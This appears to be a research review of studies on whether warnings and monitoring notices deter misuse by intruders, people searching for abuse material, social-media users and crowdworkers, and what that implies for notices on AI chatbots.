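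Even an honest answer is a prediction about how someone would act in an imagined situation. Someone who reads about a colleague copying confidential data can easily say "I wouldn't", without the debt or grievance that might tempt them in real life. Surveys like this can show what employees believe about monitoring and which threats they take seriously, but researchers need records of behaviour, like those from the restaurants, to measure how many acts of misuse a notice prevents.

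### How employees differ from chatbot users

An employer knows who its workers are and can dismiss them. The thefts that Restaurant Guard detected, both before and after its introduction, averaged about $7 a week for each server, which is little to risk a job for. Under the four-option model, a believable threat of dismissal should stop nearly all such thefts. Many continued, which suggests that staff soon realised how rarely managers fired anyone, or doubted that the software would detect their thefts. Losing a free chatbot account matters much less than losing a job, so a notice on a chatbot would have to overcome the same doubts with a weaker threat.

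Leaving is also harder for employees than for chatbot users. A waiter who wants to avoid the monitoring software has to find another restaurant, yet known thieves were still more likely to leave. If some people change jobs to escape monitoring, many more chatbot users would presumably change apps.

However, notices may backfire less among chatbot users than among employees. Many employees are monitored all day and expect some trust from their employer. People who use a chatbot for a few minutes have a weaker relationship with the company, so they have less reason to feel betrayed or to punish it. The loss of responsibility that Thiel and colleagues describe could still affect chatbot users, because it does not depend on such a relationship.

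An employer can identify and discipline employees who use an AI system through a company account, and the workplace findings apply to them fairly directly. But these employees can often switch to another system without changing jobs, by opening a personal AI account on their own phone. Siegel and colleagues note a similar limit on monitoring company computers, which became less useful against private internet use once employees could browse on smartphones instead.

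## Warnings shown to computer intruders and to people searching for abuse material

Employees know all day that someone may be monitoring them, whereas a chatbot user may see a warning only in the seconds after making a harmful request. Criminologists have tested such brief warnings on people who break into computers and people who search for child sexual abuse material. These people resemble chatbot users more closely than waiters or bicycle thieves do, because they are at a keyboard in the middle of a forbidden act, and whoever runs the computer or website can see what they type but may not know who they are.

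### What intruders do after a warning

Researchers study intruders with honeypots, which are computers or websites set up as bait to record what visitors do. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two honeypot experiments. The first recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502 computers. Some computers displayed a warning banner once an intruder got in, and the others did not.

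The banner shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or break in less often. This is restrictive deterrence, because people still committed the forbidden act but spent less time on it. If a monitoring notice had the same effect on AI users, it would shorten harmful conversations without reducing their number.

In repeat intrusions, the banner had less effect when the computer had a fast internet connection. These computers are more useful to an intruder who wants to send spam or attack other machines. If that is why the banner worked less well, the result fits the four-option model, in which people who expect a larger benefit are harder to deter.

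A shorter intrusion can be just as harmful, because an intruder can copy a file quickly. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, looked instead at whether intruders typed any commands. Their banner was about surveillance, so it was also closer to a monitoring notice. They randomly chose which vulnerable computers at a large American university would show it. Among first intrusions that lasted a long time, intruders were less likely to type commands if the computer showed the banner. On later visits, the likelihood that they typed commands depended on both the banner and whether an intruder had typed any on that computer before.

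Wilson and colleagues call their findings "modest support" for restrictive deterrence, but even that may slightly overstate the evidence. If banners shorten intrusions, intruders who stay a long time despite a banner may differ from those who stay a long time without one. Comparing only the longer intrusions would then lose some of the benefit of random assignment.

The effect of a warning may also depend on the intruder's level of access. *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) compared intruders who had administrators' access with intruders who had ordinary access, using 300 internet addresses at an American university. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the banner made no difference to how much intruders with administrators' access explored the system. The summary is less clear about those with ordinary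 access. It lists no significant effect on whether intruders overall explored the system or changed file permissions, but describes a significant effect on how they did so, presumably among those with ordinary access. Intruders with administrators' access can often delete the record of an intrusion, which might explain why a warning would worry them less.

Threats may even increase intruders' activity. In a doctoral thesis, Jones (2014) tested three banners on a Chinese university's network: an appeal to the intruder's conscience, a threat of legal punishment and a vaguer threat. According to the summary in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017), the appeal deterred intruders, while both threats led them to type more commands than intruders who saw no banner.

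Howell and colleagues used the same data to check whether threats made intruders more careful. A careful intruder might begin with commands that show who else is logged in. Between 56% and 62% of active intruders in all four groups began with a command of this general type, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. Only one of 36 comparisons with the group that saw no banner was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

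The comparison covers only 478 of the 1,548 break-ins, because in the rest nobody typed anything. Howell and colleagues suggest that the most cautious intruders may have left without typing, in which case the analysis missed them. After the two threats, 135 and 130 intruders typed commands, compared with 132 after no banner and 81 after the appeal to conscience. If random assignment produced four groups of about equal size, the threats drove away almost nobody before they typed. Howell and colleagues also point out that some intruders on a Chinese network may not have been able to read the banners.

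All these banners appeared after the intruder had broken in, so they could not prevent the break-in. Some of the silent intruders may have been programs that guess passwords automatically, which a warning cannot deter. A chatbot can show its warning earlier, before the user has gained anything from the request.

### One click on a fake pornography site

Researchers can't ethically offer people abuse material to test whether warnings deter them. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021), an Australian study, used "barely legal" pornography, which shows adult women who may look younger, as a stand-in. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, notes research suggesting that such pornography can lead people towards abuse material.

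The researchers built a working bodybuilding website, promoted it on social media to men aged 18 to 30, and placed fake advertisements for a pornography site on it. When a man clicked on one, the software either took him straight to the site's entrance page or first covered his screen with a warning. The researchers recorded whether he then clicked "enter" on the entrance page, which led only to a message about routine maintenance. The 419 men did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to try to look good to the researchers, as people answering a survey might.

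One of the four warnings, "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users", was very close to a monitoring notice. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and investigators can often trace it to a household. Without a warning, 27% of the men turned back. The tracing warning had an odds ratio of 2.64, which means that about 49% turned back. A warning that viewing the material might be illegal and lead to arrest did about as well, with an odds ratio of 2.99, or about 52%. The other two warnings, about harm to viewers and harm to the women shown, had smaller effects.

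Two later trials used the same bodybuilding site. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, again used "barely legal" pornography and compared a deterrent message with messages that encouraged men to get therapeutic help. The table leaves out the two warnings about harm. Figures marked "about" are calculated from odds ratios.

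| Trial | Warning | Men | Clicked "enter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 100 | 73% |
| 2021 | Police may trace users | 81 | About 51% |
| 2021 | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| 2022 | None | 102 | 60% |
| 2022 | Sharing images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 177 | 43% |
| 2022 | The same, with a cartoon of an arrest | 249 | 38% |
| 2024 | None | 100 | About 73% |
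| 2024 | Deterrent message with an image | 117 | 35% |
| 2024 | Offer of help | 120 | About 40% |
| 2024 | Offer of help with an image | 137 | 47% |

Every warning in the table reduced the share of men who clicked, but the groups were too small to show by exactly how much. The tracing warning could plausibly have raised the share who turned back by between 8 and 36 percentage points. CrimeSolutions records that the first two trials used one-sided statistical tests, which don't account for the possibility that a warning attracts people and so make it easier to call a deterrent effect significant. Jones's results with intruders suggest that this is a real possibility.

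The 2024 trial may also not be fully independent of the 2021 trial. Its unwarned group had 100 men, and the published odds ratios imply that 73 of them clicked "enter". Both numbers are the same as in 2021, so the researchers may have used the same unwarned group in both trials.

None of the trials included a neutral full-screen message for comparison. Warned men had to dismiss a message before they reached the entrance page, and some may have left because of the extra step. All four warnings in the 2021 trial also began with a statement that the women were only just above the legal age and might look younger, which could have deterred some men even without any mention of the police.

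The trials used legal pornography, which could bias the results in either direction. A man who is mildly curious about a legal site loses little by leaving it. Someone who wants abuse material has more to fear from the police, but has presumably already accepted some risk. The trials also measured only one click, so they can't show whether the men looked at any less pornography afterwards or just opened a different site. CrimeSolutions rates the warnings "Effective", which is reasonable if the aim is to stop that click.

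### Millions of warnings on working search services

Services where people actually search for abuse material can provide much larger samples, but they rarely have a comparison group that sees no warning. Since February 2021, the British version of the pornography site Pornhub has responded to banned searches with a page that explains that abuse material is illegal and directs people to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline. In March 2022 the site added reThink, a simple chatbot that gives prewritten answers and directs people to the same helpline.

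Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, examined nearly 2.2 million sessions that triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% triggered only one. Smith (2024) concludes in *Chatbots and warning messages* that one message was enough to stop the searches in those sessions. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs the helpline, published Smith's account.

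Scanlan and colleagues could not support that conclusion by comparing searches before and after the warnings began, because they had no data from before. Some of those people would have searched only once anyway. Others may have concluded that Pornhub didn't have what they wanted and gone to another site. Some of the banned terms were also ambiguous, and someone who typed one innocently had no reason to repeat it.

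The data also counted sessions rather than people. Pornhub tracked each browser with a cookie, so a session could last for months or end as soon as someone closed a private window. A man who made one banned search in a new private window every night would have appeared in the data as many people who each stopped after one warning.

The chatbot was switched off in July 2023, which allows a more useful comparison. In July 2021, when Pornhub had only the warning page, 0.101% of British searches triggered it. The figure was 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot, and 0.088% in July 2023, without it. The chatbot may therefore have reduced banned searches, even though it was meant to offer help, not to threaten anyone. But Pornhub had also changed the wording of the warning page twice in the two months before the chatbot was switched off. When the chatbot returned in August 2023, the rate of banned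 searches did not differ significantly from the rate in the period with only a warning page, although there was little data for this comparison.

Some people took the warning as a sign that someone was watching them. The helpline identified 68 calls and chats from people who had probably come from the warning page or chatbot. Several feared that they were on a watch list or would go to jail, while others wanted technical help removing the warning so they could carry on. In about 5,600 sessions, roughly one in 400, repeated warnings seemed to have no effect.

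The chatbot also became less persuasive over time, most noticeably after the first three months. Users' requests for information about the helpline fell faster than the number of sessions in which the chatbot appeared. Scanlan and colleagues think the same people were probably seeing it repeatedly. Those people may have become used to it, like the computer users who stopped noticing security warnings.

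Since 2013, Google has shown a warning above the results of searches for abuse material. Until early 2025, the usual warning focused on illegality and where to report abuse images. Google then changed it in several countries to stress the consequences of looking for such material and to put confidential help first. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Google, measured what happened when the wording changed, in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*.

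Umbach and colleagues looked at whether people who searched for abuse material did so again in the same session. They calculated how much the share of repeat searchers changed in nine countries that got the new message, then subtracted the change over the same weeks in five countries where Google showed no message. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects both groups of countries equally. The estimated drop was 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0), or 5.6 points when they used only European countries.

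The estimate is based on over a million sessions, so it is much more precise than those from the Australian trials, but it depends on the two groups of countries being comparable. Umbach and colleagues had only three weeks of data from before the change to check this. They also tried comparing languages within the same countries, but had to abandon that analysis because the groups were already following different trends before the change.

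The timing of the effect is also slightly puzzling, because it took about two weeks to become statistically clear even though each person either saw the new message during a session or did not. The effect then seemed to stabilise after seven weeks, which makes it unlikely that people were reacting only to the message's novelty.

News stories can change the share of repeat searchers without any change in misuse. In March 2025, the Danish police arrested a former politician in a case about abuse material, and many Danes searched for the story. Many of them probably made a single search that Google's software mistook for an attempt to find such material. These extra searchers lowered the share of repeat searchers in the comparison countries, which made the new message look less effective that week.

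The 3.8 points are the advantage of the new message over the old one, not the effect of having a warning. Umbach and colleagues believe the old message had already reduced searches. If so, the full effect is larger than 3.8 points, but the study can't show how much larger. It also can't show where people went next, because in Google's records a person who gives up looks the same as one who closes the page and opens Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses.

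Ahmia, a search engine for Tor sites, blocks searches for abuse material. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 days in 2025 during which banned searches triggered 3.1 million warnings. In the first half, everyone saw Ahmia's existing page about help. In the second half, Ahmia showed one of nine new messages each day, except on every tenth day, when it mixed all nine at random. Eight of the messages contained arguments about the law, the harm to children, the ease of getting help or the searcher's own distress. The ninth only described a self-help programme.

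The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.7% to 15.7%. Part of this rise came from a simpler page layout, since even the neutral message had a click rate of 12.2% on the random days, well above the old page's rate. All eight persuasive messages had higher click rates than the neutral one. The best, at about 20%, stressed that searching for and viewing the images adds to the harm to children.

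Banned searches did not clearly fall, whichever message people saw. The odds ratio for the change when the new messages began was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.13), so the data are compatible with a worthwhile reduction, no change or a small increase.

The measure was also too coarse to detect much. Ahmia doesn't track individuals, so Ó Ciardha and colleagues had to use the share of each day's searches that triggered a warning. People see a warning only after making a banned search, so it can prevent only later ones. Someone who saw a threat of arrest on Monday and stayed away for the rest of the week would have reduced the number of banned searches on days when Ahmia showed other messages.

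Another explanation, from Ó Ciardha and colleagues, is that the people easiest to deter may have stopped before the experiment began. Banned searches on Ahmia had already fallen by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, while total searches doubled. These people may also have gone elsewhere, since Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, found that such material was easily available through 21 of the 26 leading Tor search engines.

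A survey of more than 6,000 people who were searching for abuse material had more hopeful results. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it, according to *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report by Protect Children, a Finnish charity that also took part in the Ahmia study. That figure includes people who only thought about stopping. Everyone surveyed was still searching, so the warnings they remembered had not stopped them for good.

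### Does the threat of tracing have to be credible?

In the Australian trial, a warning about IP addresses persuaded many men not to continue. On Tor, the same warning would be much less believable. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that users there know investigators can't easily trace them, and Ahmia's *Privacy Policy* states that its logs contain no IP addresses. None of the nine new messages mentioned tracing, but one warned that viewing such images puts people at risk of arrest. That warning did not reduce banned searches any more than the neutral message did.

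The contrast suggests that a threat deters people only if they think someone can identify them, as deterrence theory would predict. The weak and mixed results with intruders fit this explanation. Howell and colleagues note that intruders often connect through a chain of other computers to hide who they are, so a banner about the law may not have worried them much.

But the two sets of results differ in too many other ways to settle the question:

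- The Australian trials compared a warning with no warning, while the Ahmia experiment compared several warnings with one another. If every message on Ahmia deterred people equally, simply by interrupting them, the number of banned searches would not vary with the wording.
- The Australian researchers followed each man to his next click. Ó Ciardha and colleagues could see only daily totals.
- The Australian men were looking at a bodybuilding site when an advertisement caught their attention. People on Ahmia had installed special software and typed a search for illegal material, so they were probably more determined.

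The Google study doesn't fill this gap. Google's users are easier to trace than Tor's, but this study, too, compared one message with another, and the new message differed from the old one in several ways.

A better test would vary only whether the threat was believable, and keep the warning, the outcome and the type of people the same. An AI provider could randomly show users who make a harmful request either a general statement that staff may review the conversation or the same statement with their account name added. If the version with the name reduced further harmful requests more, the threat of identification would be adding to the deterrent effect.

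Until someone runs a test like this, the Australian trials are probably the better guide to how users will respond to warnings when a provider can identify them, and the Ahmia experiment is the better guide when it can't.

### Threats and offers of help

Many warnings about abuse material combine a threat with an offer of help, so it isn't obvious whether people respond to the threat or the offer. In the 2024 Australian trial, the plain offer of help kept out nearly as many men as the deterrent message did, and the difference of about 5 percentage points could easily be chance. So for at least some people, a warning doesn't have to be frightening to work. But the offer may still have made men feel watched, because it implies that the website has detected what they are doing. The anxious callers to the British helpline seem to have realised this.

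People's opinions of warnings are a poor guide to how they will react. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a study in which participants ranked search-engine messages. The participants expected warnings about the law to deter people best, and messages about the ease and benefits of getting help to persuade people to seek it. On Ahmia, the messages about harm to children produced the most clicks for help. The messages about the searcher's distress produced the fewest of the eight, even though one version promised relief from shame, guilt and anxiety. People interviewed earlier had also favoured a calm, hopeful tone, but they were already in treatment, as Umbach and colleagues point out. An AI provider that asked users which notice would deter them could therefore choose less effective wording.

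On most services, few people click for help. On Google, 0.73% of sessions in the nine countries included a click on a help button. In Britain, where the old message already had such a button, the share rose from 0.5% to 1.7% after the redesign. Pornhub displayed its chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led to only 490 recorded visits to the helpline's website. Ahmia's figures are much higher, but its warning page replaces the search results, so there is little else to click on. Some people may also have followed the link out of curiosity or in the hope of finding what they had searched for. The higher figures therefore don't necessarily mean that Tor users are keener to get help.

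Threats and offers of help also differ in what they encourage people to do instead of openly misusing the system. In the four-option model, a threat lowers the value of open misuse, which can make hiding or moving the better choice. An offer of help raises the value of stopping, which was zero in the earlier example, without making hiding or moving more attractive. The curious user, for whom open misuse was worth 4 before the notice, would stop if help were worth 5. The committed user would need help worth more than 29, which is unlikely because few people who want something that much are also eager to give it up.

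Offers of help suit people who are unhappy about what they are doing, as some people who search for abuse material clearly are. Some people who use a chatbot while planning violence might also accept help. Fraudsters and students using AI to meet an essay deadline have no comparable wish to stop. OpenAI's new ChatGPT warnings combine a threat with an offer of help. They apply to attempts to find abuse material, where the evidence for that combination is strongest. The company would need new evidence before using the same approach against scams.

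## Moderation notices on social platforms

Someone who posts an insult or an off-topic joke on a social platform may not know they are breaking a rule, whereas people who search for abuse material usually know they are breaking the law. A notice on a social platform can therefore work by teaching the rule as well as by threatening a penalty. Most of the misconduct in the studies below, such as abuse and hateful language, breaks a platform's rules but is often legal.

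### Rules pinned above a discussion

In 2016, Reddit's science forum had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who removed roughly half of all comments by newcomers. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment with 2,190 of the forum's discussions over 29 days. Matias's software pinned a notice above some of the discussions, and the moderators did not know which ones had it.

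The notice listed what moderators would remove, including jokes, abuse and medical advice. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* gives the notice's last sentence as "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." Newcomers therefore learned the rules and how many people enforced them.

The notice raised the chance that a newcomer's comment followed the rules by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5%. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average, which a frightening message would be unlikely to do. Perhaps newcomers were more willing to comment once they knew what was welcome and that someone would remove abuse.

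Matias acknowledges that total removals may have risen even though the share of bad comments fell, because there were more comments. For every 100 newcomer comments without the notice, moderators would have removed about 48. With it, there would have been 170 comments, of which they would have removed about 67. Matias also could not see people who read the notice and left, so he can't say whether the same people behaved better or different people chose to comment.

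Vaguer reminders may have less effect. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven types of message, including appeals to social norms, empathy and reputation, as they entered a simulated newsfeed. None significantly reduced engagement with harmful content.

### Personal warnings of suspension

A warning addressed to one person is harder to ignore than a pinned notice. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested such warnings on Twitter users who had good reason to believe them, because Twitter had just suspended someone they followed.

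In July 2020, the researchers saved the follower lists of 5,754 new accounts that had used hateful language. Twitter suspended 59 of these accounts within two weeks. Among the followers of 27 of the suspended accounts, the researchers found 4,327 people who used a term from a list of hateful words in at least 3% of their tweets. They randomly assigned these people to a control group or one of six warnings. Each warning said that Twitter had suspended an account the person followed and that hateful language could get them suspended too. The researchers tweeted the warnings publicly from accounts they had created, each with about 100 followers.

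Over the next week, the share of tweets containing hateful terms fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of 7%, a drop of about 10%. After a month, the researchers detected no effect. They saw no sign of a backlash at either point, but warn that people might react differently to an official message from Twitter.

The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics (2021) compared six warnings and found differences small enough to be due to chance. The largest measured reduction in hateful language, 15% to 20%, followed a polite warning that used the phrase "every right to express yourself" before it mentioned suspension. The two warnings that stressed what a user would lose did worst, and neither had a statistically clear effect.

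Yildirim and colleagues did not find that people with many followers reacted more strongly to the warnings, or that anonymous users reacted less. Both patterns would be expected if fear of losing an account explained the result, since people with many followers have more to lose and anonymous users have less. They suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language rather than fear a penalty. They did not test a message without a threat, so their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

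The effect may have faded because users forgot a single tweet, or because nothing happened to them. Hateful language was a poor predictor of suspension on Twitter. In one sample analysed in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), users who had posted hateful content were no more likely to be suspended than others, and in another they were about 5 percentage points more likely.

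The researchers also measured hateful language with a fixed list of words, so a user who switched to coded spellings would have looked the same as one who stopped using hateful language.

### Asking users to reconsider

A warning sent after a post appears can't prevent that post. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes Twitter's attempt in early 2021 to intervene before a user posted. When someone pressed "Reply" to send a message that a classifier scored as offensive, a box asked whether they wanted to review it. They could send it unchanged, edit it or delete it. The box did not threaten a penalty, but it showed users that software had examined their words before anyone else saw them.

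The six-week trial included 219,052 users, and a random half saw the prompts. That half sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the other half, while their total number of replies did not change significantly. When prompted, users sent 69% of the replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%.

The researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals and judged that 37% had become less offensive, 3% had become more offensive, and 60% were just as offensive. In 18% of the edited replies, users had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. These disguised replies made up about 4% of all prompted replies, while those that users made less offensive made up about 8%.

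The researchers also used the classifier to count offensive replies, so the count may have missed some of the disguised ones. This could have exaggerated the benefit, but not by much. Users in the prompted group each wrote about two replies that qualified for a prompt, and 4% of those is 0.08 replies per user, compared with a total drop of 0.40.

The prompts also seem to have changed what people wrote later. About 13% fewer people in the prompted group than in the control group went on to write five or more replies that qualified for a prompt. Frequent offenders canceled their first prompted reply 11% of the time, the same rate as other users. But users became more likely to send a reply unchanged each time they saw a prompt, so they habituated to the prompts as people do to security warnings.

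The control group saw no box, so the trial can't separate the effect of the question from the effects of a few seconds' delay or of learning that Twitter was checking.

### When the platform removes a comment

Facebook's system for comments that incite violence comes closer to isolating the effect of telling users. A classifier scores each comment. If the score is above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from most readers without telling the author. If it is above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and sends the author a warning.

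*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) drew on 412 million Facebook comments and used a regression discontinuity design, comparing users whose comments scored just above a moderation threshold with users whose comments scored just below it. Because such comments are nearly identical, differences in what the users did next probably come from Facebook's response.

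Deleting comments had a significant effect on whether the people who wrote them broke the rules again, but hiding comments did not. The table shows the effect of deletion on people with no recent violations, who received only a warning. Each row gives the running total since the deletion.

| Days since deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in later comments that Facebook hid or deleted |
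|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 | −0.12 |
| 14 | −5.7 | −0.14 |
| 21 | −4.0 (not significant) | −0.20 |
| 28 | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.19 |

In the first week, people whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold wrote about 13 comments on average, of which Facebook hid or deleted 0.23. Having a comment deleted roughly halved violations, partly because people commented about a third less. Violations per comment fell by about a quarter. After four weeks, people whose comments had been deleted were commenting almost as much as usual but still had fewer violations in total.

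The effect on rule-breaking probably weakened after the first week, since about 60% of the four-week reduction occurred in that week, even if people did not compensate by breaking more rules later. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues nevertheless call the effect long-lasting.

Comments just below the deletion threshold were mostly hidden already, so the study compares a silent penalty with one the commenter learns about, under the same monitoring. The result supports the claim that only perceived risk deters, but doesn't prove it, because deletion also removes the comment completely and so prevents replies that might have provoked the commenter further.

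That second explanation has some support. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people. They had no way of knowing that Facebook had deleted anything, so they can't have been deterred, and the argument probably cooled down. But seeing less abuse does not always improve behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports a trial on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor that cut users' views of offensive posts by 95%. Those users wrote no fewer offensive posts.

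### Explaining the removal

Platforms that notify users of a removal can also explain the reason for it. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to link explanations with users' later behaviour. According to a summary by Katsaros and colleagues, users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. A companion survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), found that people who had read the rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to post again. Neither study assigned explanations at random, and forums that explain removals may differ from others in many ways.

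The benefit of a removal message seems to depend on the offence. Zhou, Young and colleagues (*Who, Why, and How*, 2026) followed users after 11.8 million removal messages on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They counted users as compliant if they kept posting without an unusual number of further removals. On a scale from 0 to 1, compliance averaged 0.88 after removals for formatting mistakes and 0.77 after removals for harmful or illegal content. Hardly any features of a message's wording reliably improved compliance after harmful content. Longer messages were followed by more violations, although moderators may write more to people who are already arguing with them.

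Users complied more after messages from bots than after messages from human moderators. This is surprising, since workers in the experiments on algorithmic monitoring resented being monitored by an algorithm more than by a person. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users take a bot's message less personally. Bots also handle easier cases, and more than half of their messages concerned matters such as an account being too new. But the difference remained when the researchers compared removals for the same kind of offence.

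### Private messages and voice chat

These studies mostly concern public posts. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) reports a randomised trial on Pigg Party, a Japanese app whose users chat through avatars. The app's monitoring covered private messages, and the violations included asking for personal details, dates or sexual photos.

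A model predicted which users were likely to break these rules or be targeted by someone who did. Each day, up to 200 of them received a message saying they used the app in a similar way to people who had got into trouble. The message listed three rules, such as not sending pictures of oneself, and said that an algorithm had selected the recipients. It did not threaten any penalty. The trial included 12,842 high-risk users who were eligible for messages and 12,844 who were not.

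Violations by women fell for 12 weeks, far longer than the one-week effect of the Twitter warnings, but the effect on men was limited. Deterrence is probably not the main explanation. The same message went to likely offenders and likely victims, and a girl who sent photos to a predator would count as a violator, so some of the drop may have come from girls protecting themselves.

Voice chat in games also feels fairly private. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Hearing the Problem* (2025) notes that most publishers were reluctant to monitor it, partly because players expect privacy. Publishers that do monitor it report large improvements. Roblox (2026), which runs a games platform popular with children, writes that abuse reports per hour of speech fell by over 50% in the United States after it introduced a voice classifier and notifications.

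Activision, the publisher of the shooting game Call of Duty, gives similar figures. Its *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) reports that repeat voice offenders fell by 67% after the company improved enforcement in June 2024. By November 2025, Activision had sent over 8 million warnings. *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reports that repeat offences had fallen since the previous December by 43% in one game and 38% in another.

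None of these figures comes with a control group. Players whom the company has muted have fewer chances to offend again, and the mix of players changes in the months after a game's release. Players may also report less abuse when they know software is already monitoring them. Announcing the monitoring may have had a strong effect, but the figures can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

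### Fear of punishment or learning the rule

The best evidence that penalties matter comes from two experiments in which Roblox varied how long it suspended rule-breakers. Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* reports that longer suspensions reduced reoffending, especially among first-time violators, and cut playing time by at most 2%. The study covered nearly 800,000 users, according to Northeastern University's *From Northeastern to Roblox*. A longer suspension teaches a user little more about the rule than a short one, so the extra effect probably came from the penalty itself or from the time away.

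Encouraging users to reflect on their behaviour, without a penalty, had much less effect in an experiment on Reddit. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recruited 893 people who had recently posted toxic comments and invited most of them to discuss their behaviour with a chatbot. About a fifth of the conversations they examined included some self-reflection, and some people expressed remorse. Over the next month, however, the invited group's toxic behaviour did not differ significantly from that of a control group. Only 12% of the people contacted responded, so the volunteers were probably more open to change than most.

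These people presumably knew that insults were against the rules. A reminder made a difference for newcomers to the science forum, who often did not know that jokes were banned. Among AI users, a reminder is likewise more promising for students who have never read the rules than for fraudsters who know them.

### A post has an audience

Part of the effect of Twitter's prompt to reconsider a reply may not carry over to chatbots, because people write to a chatbot in apparent privacy. Twitter users who saw the prompt could imagine how the reply's target or their own followers would react, but a chatbot user has no reader to think about except a possible reviewer. The suspension warnings on Twitter were also public, so some users may have changed their language out of embarrassment.

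In one respect, a notice could affect chatbot users more than social media users. People who post publicly know that strangers will read their posts, but many chatbot users do not expect a person to read their chats. Learning that someone may read them could therefore raise their perceived risk more.

Avoiding moderation on a social platform also shrinks a user's audience. Someone who moves from Twitter to a small, unmoderated site loses most of their readers, and fewer readers will understand someone who writes in code. A person who wants instructions from a chatbot needs only the answer, and an AI model running on their own computer may provide it just as well. In the four-option model, hiding and moving are therefore usually more attractive to chatbot users than to people who post in public.

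## What has been measured on AI systems

No published trial appears to have varied a monitoring notice on an AI service and counted attempts at harmful misuse. Such a trial would not be hard to run. An AI provider could show a notice to a random half of its accounts and run the same classifier on both halves. Twitter tested its prompts on more than 200,000 users in six weeks. Some provider may have run such a trial without publishing the result.

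The closest experiments study online workers and students who use AI when researchers or teachers don't want them to. This is mild misuse at most, and the researcher or teacher does the monitoring rather than the AI provider. There are also much larger datasets of real chatbot conversations, as well as providers' own counts of bans and reports, but neither includes a comparison group.

### Asking online workers not to use AI

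Researchers often pay people on sites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write short texts or answer surveys, and usually want a person's own words. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid 720 Prolific workers to summarise medical abstracts (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). The researchers randomly varied how they asked for the summary and how hard it was to copy the text into a chatbot. They then used a classifier to estimate how many workers in each group had used a language model.

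| Request | Ordinary page | Abstract shown as a picture | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect ("in your own words") | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The largest drop, a little over 40%, came from combining a direct request with an obstacle. Disabling copy and paste alone lowered the estimate by only 3.5 percentage points, and a direct request alone lowered it by a similar amount; both drops could easily be due to chance.

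Neither measure threatened workers with detection. But after the task, the researchers asked whether workers knew of studies that track ChatGPT use on such sites. Estimated use of a language model was 1.6 points higher among those who knew, a difference well within chance. This gives no sign of a large deterrent effect, but keen AI users may be more likely to have heard of these studies, which could mask a small one.

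The direct request may have changed what workers admitted more than what they did. On the ordinary page, the share who said they had used ChatGPT fell from 15.8% without a request to 3.0% with one, while the classifier's estimate barely changed. This is only weak evidence that workers hid their use, because each group had only about 80 people and the share admitting use rose from 4.9% to 9.1% where copy and paste was disabled. Across all groups, a stricter check identified 31 workers who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted using ChatGPT.

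Veselovsky and colleagues also point out that a researcher who disables copying and pasting prevents some cheating but loses one of the best clues that someone has used a chatbot.

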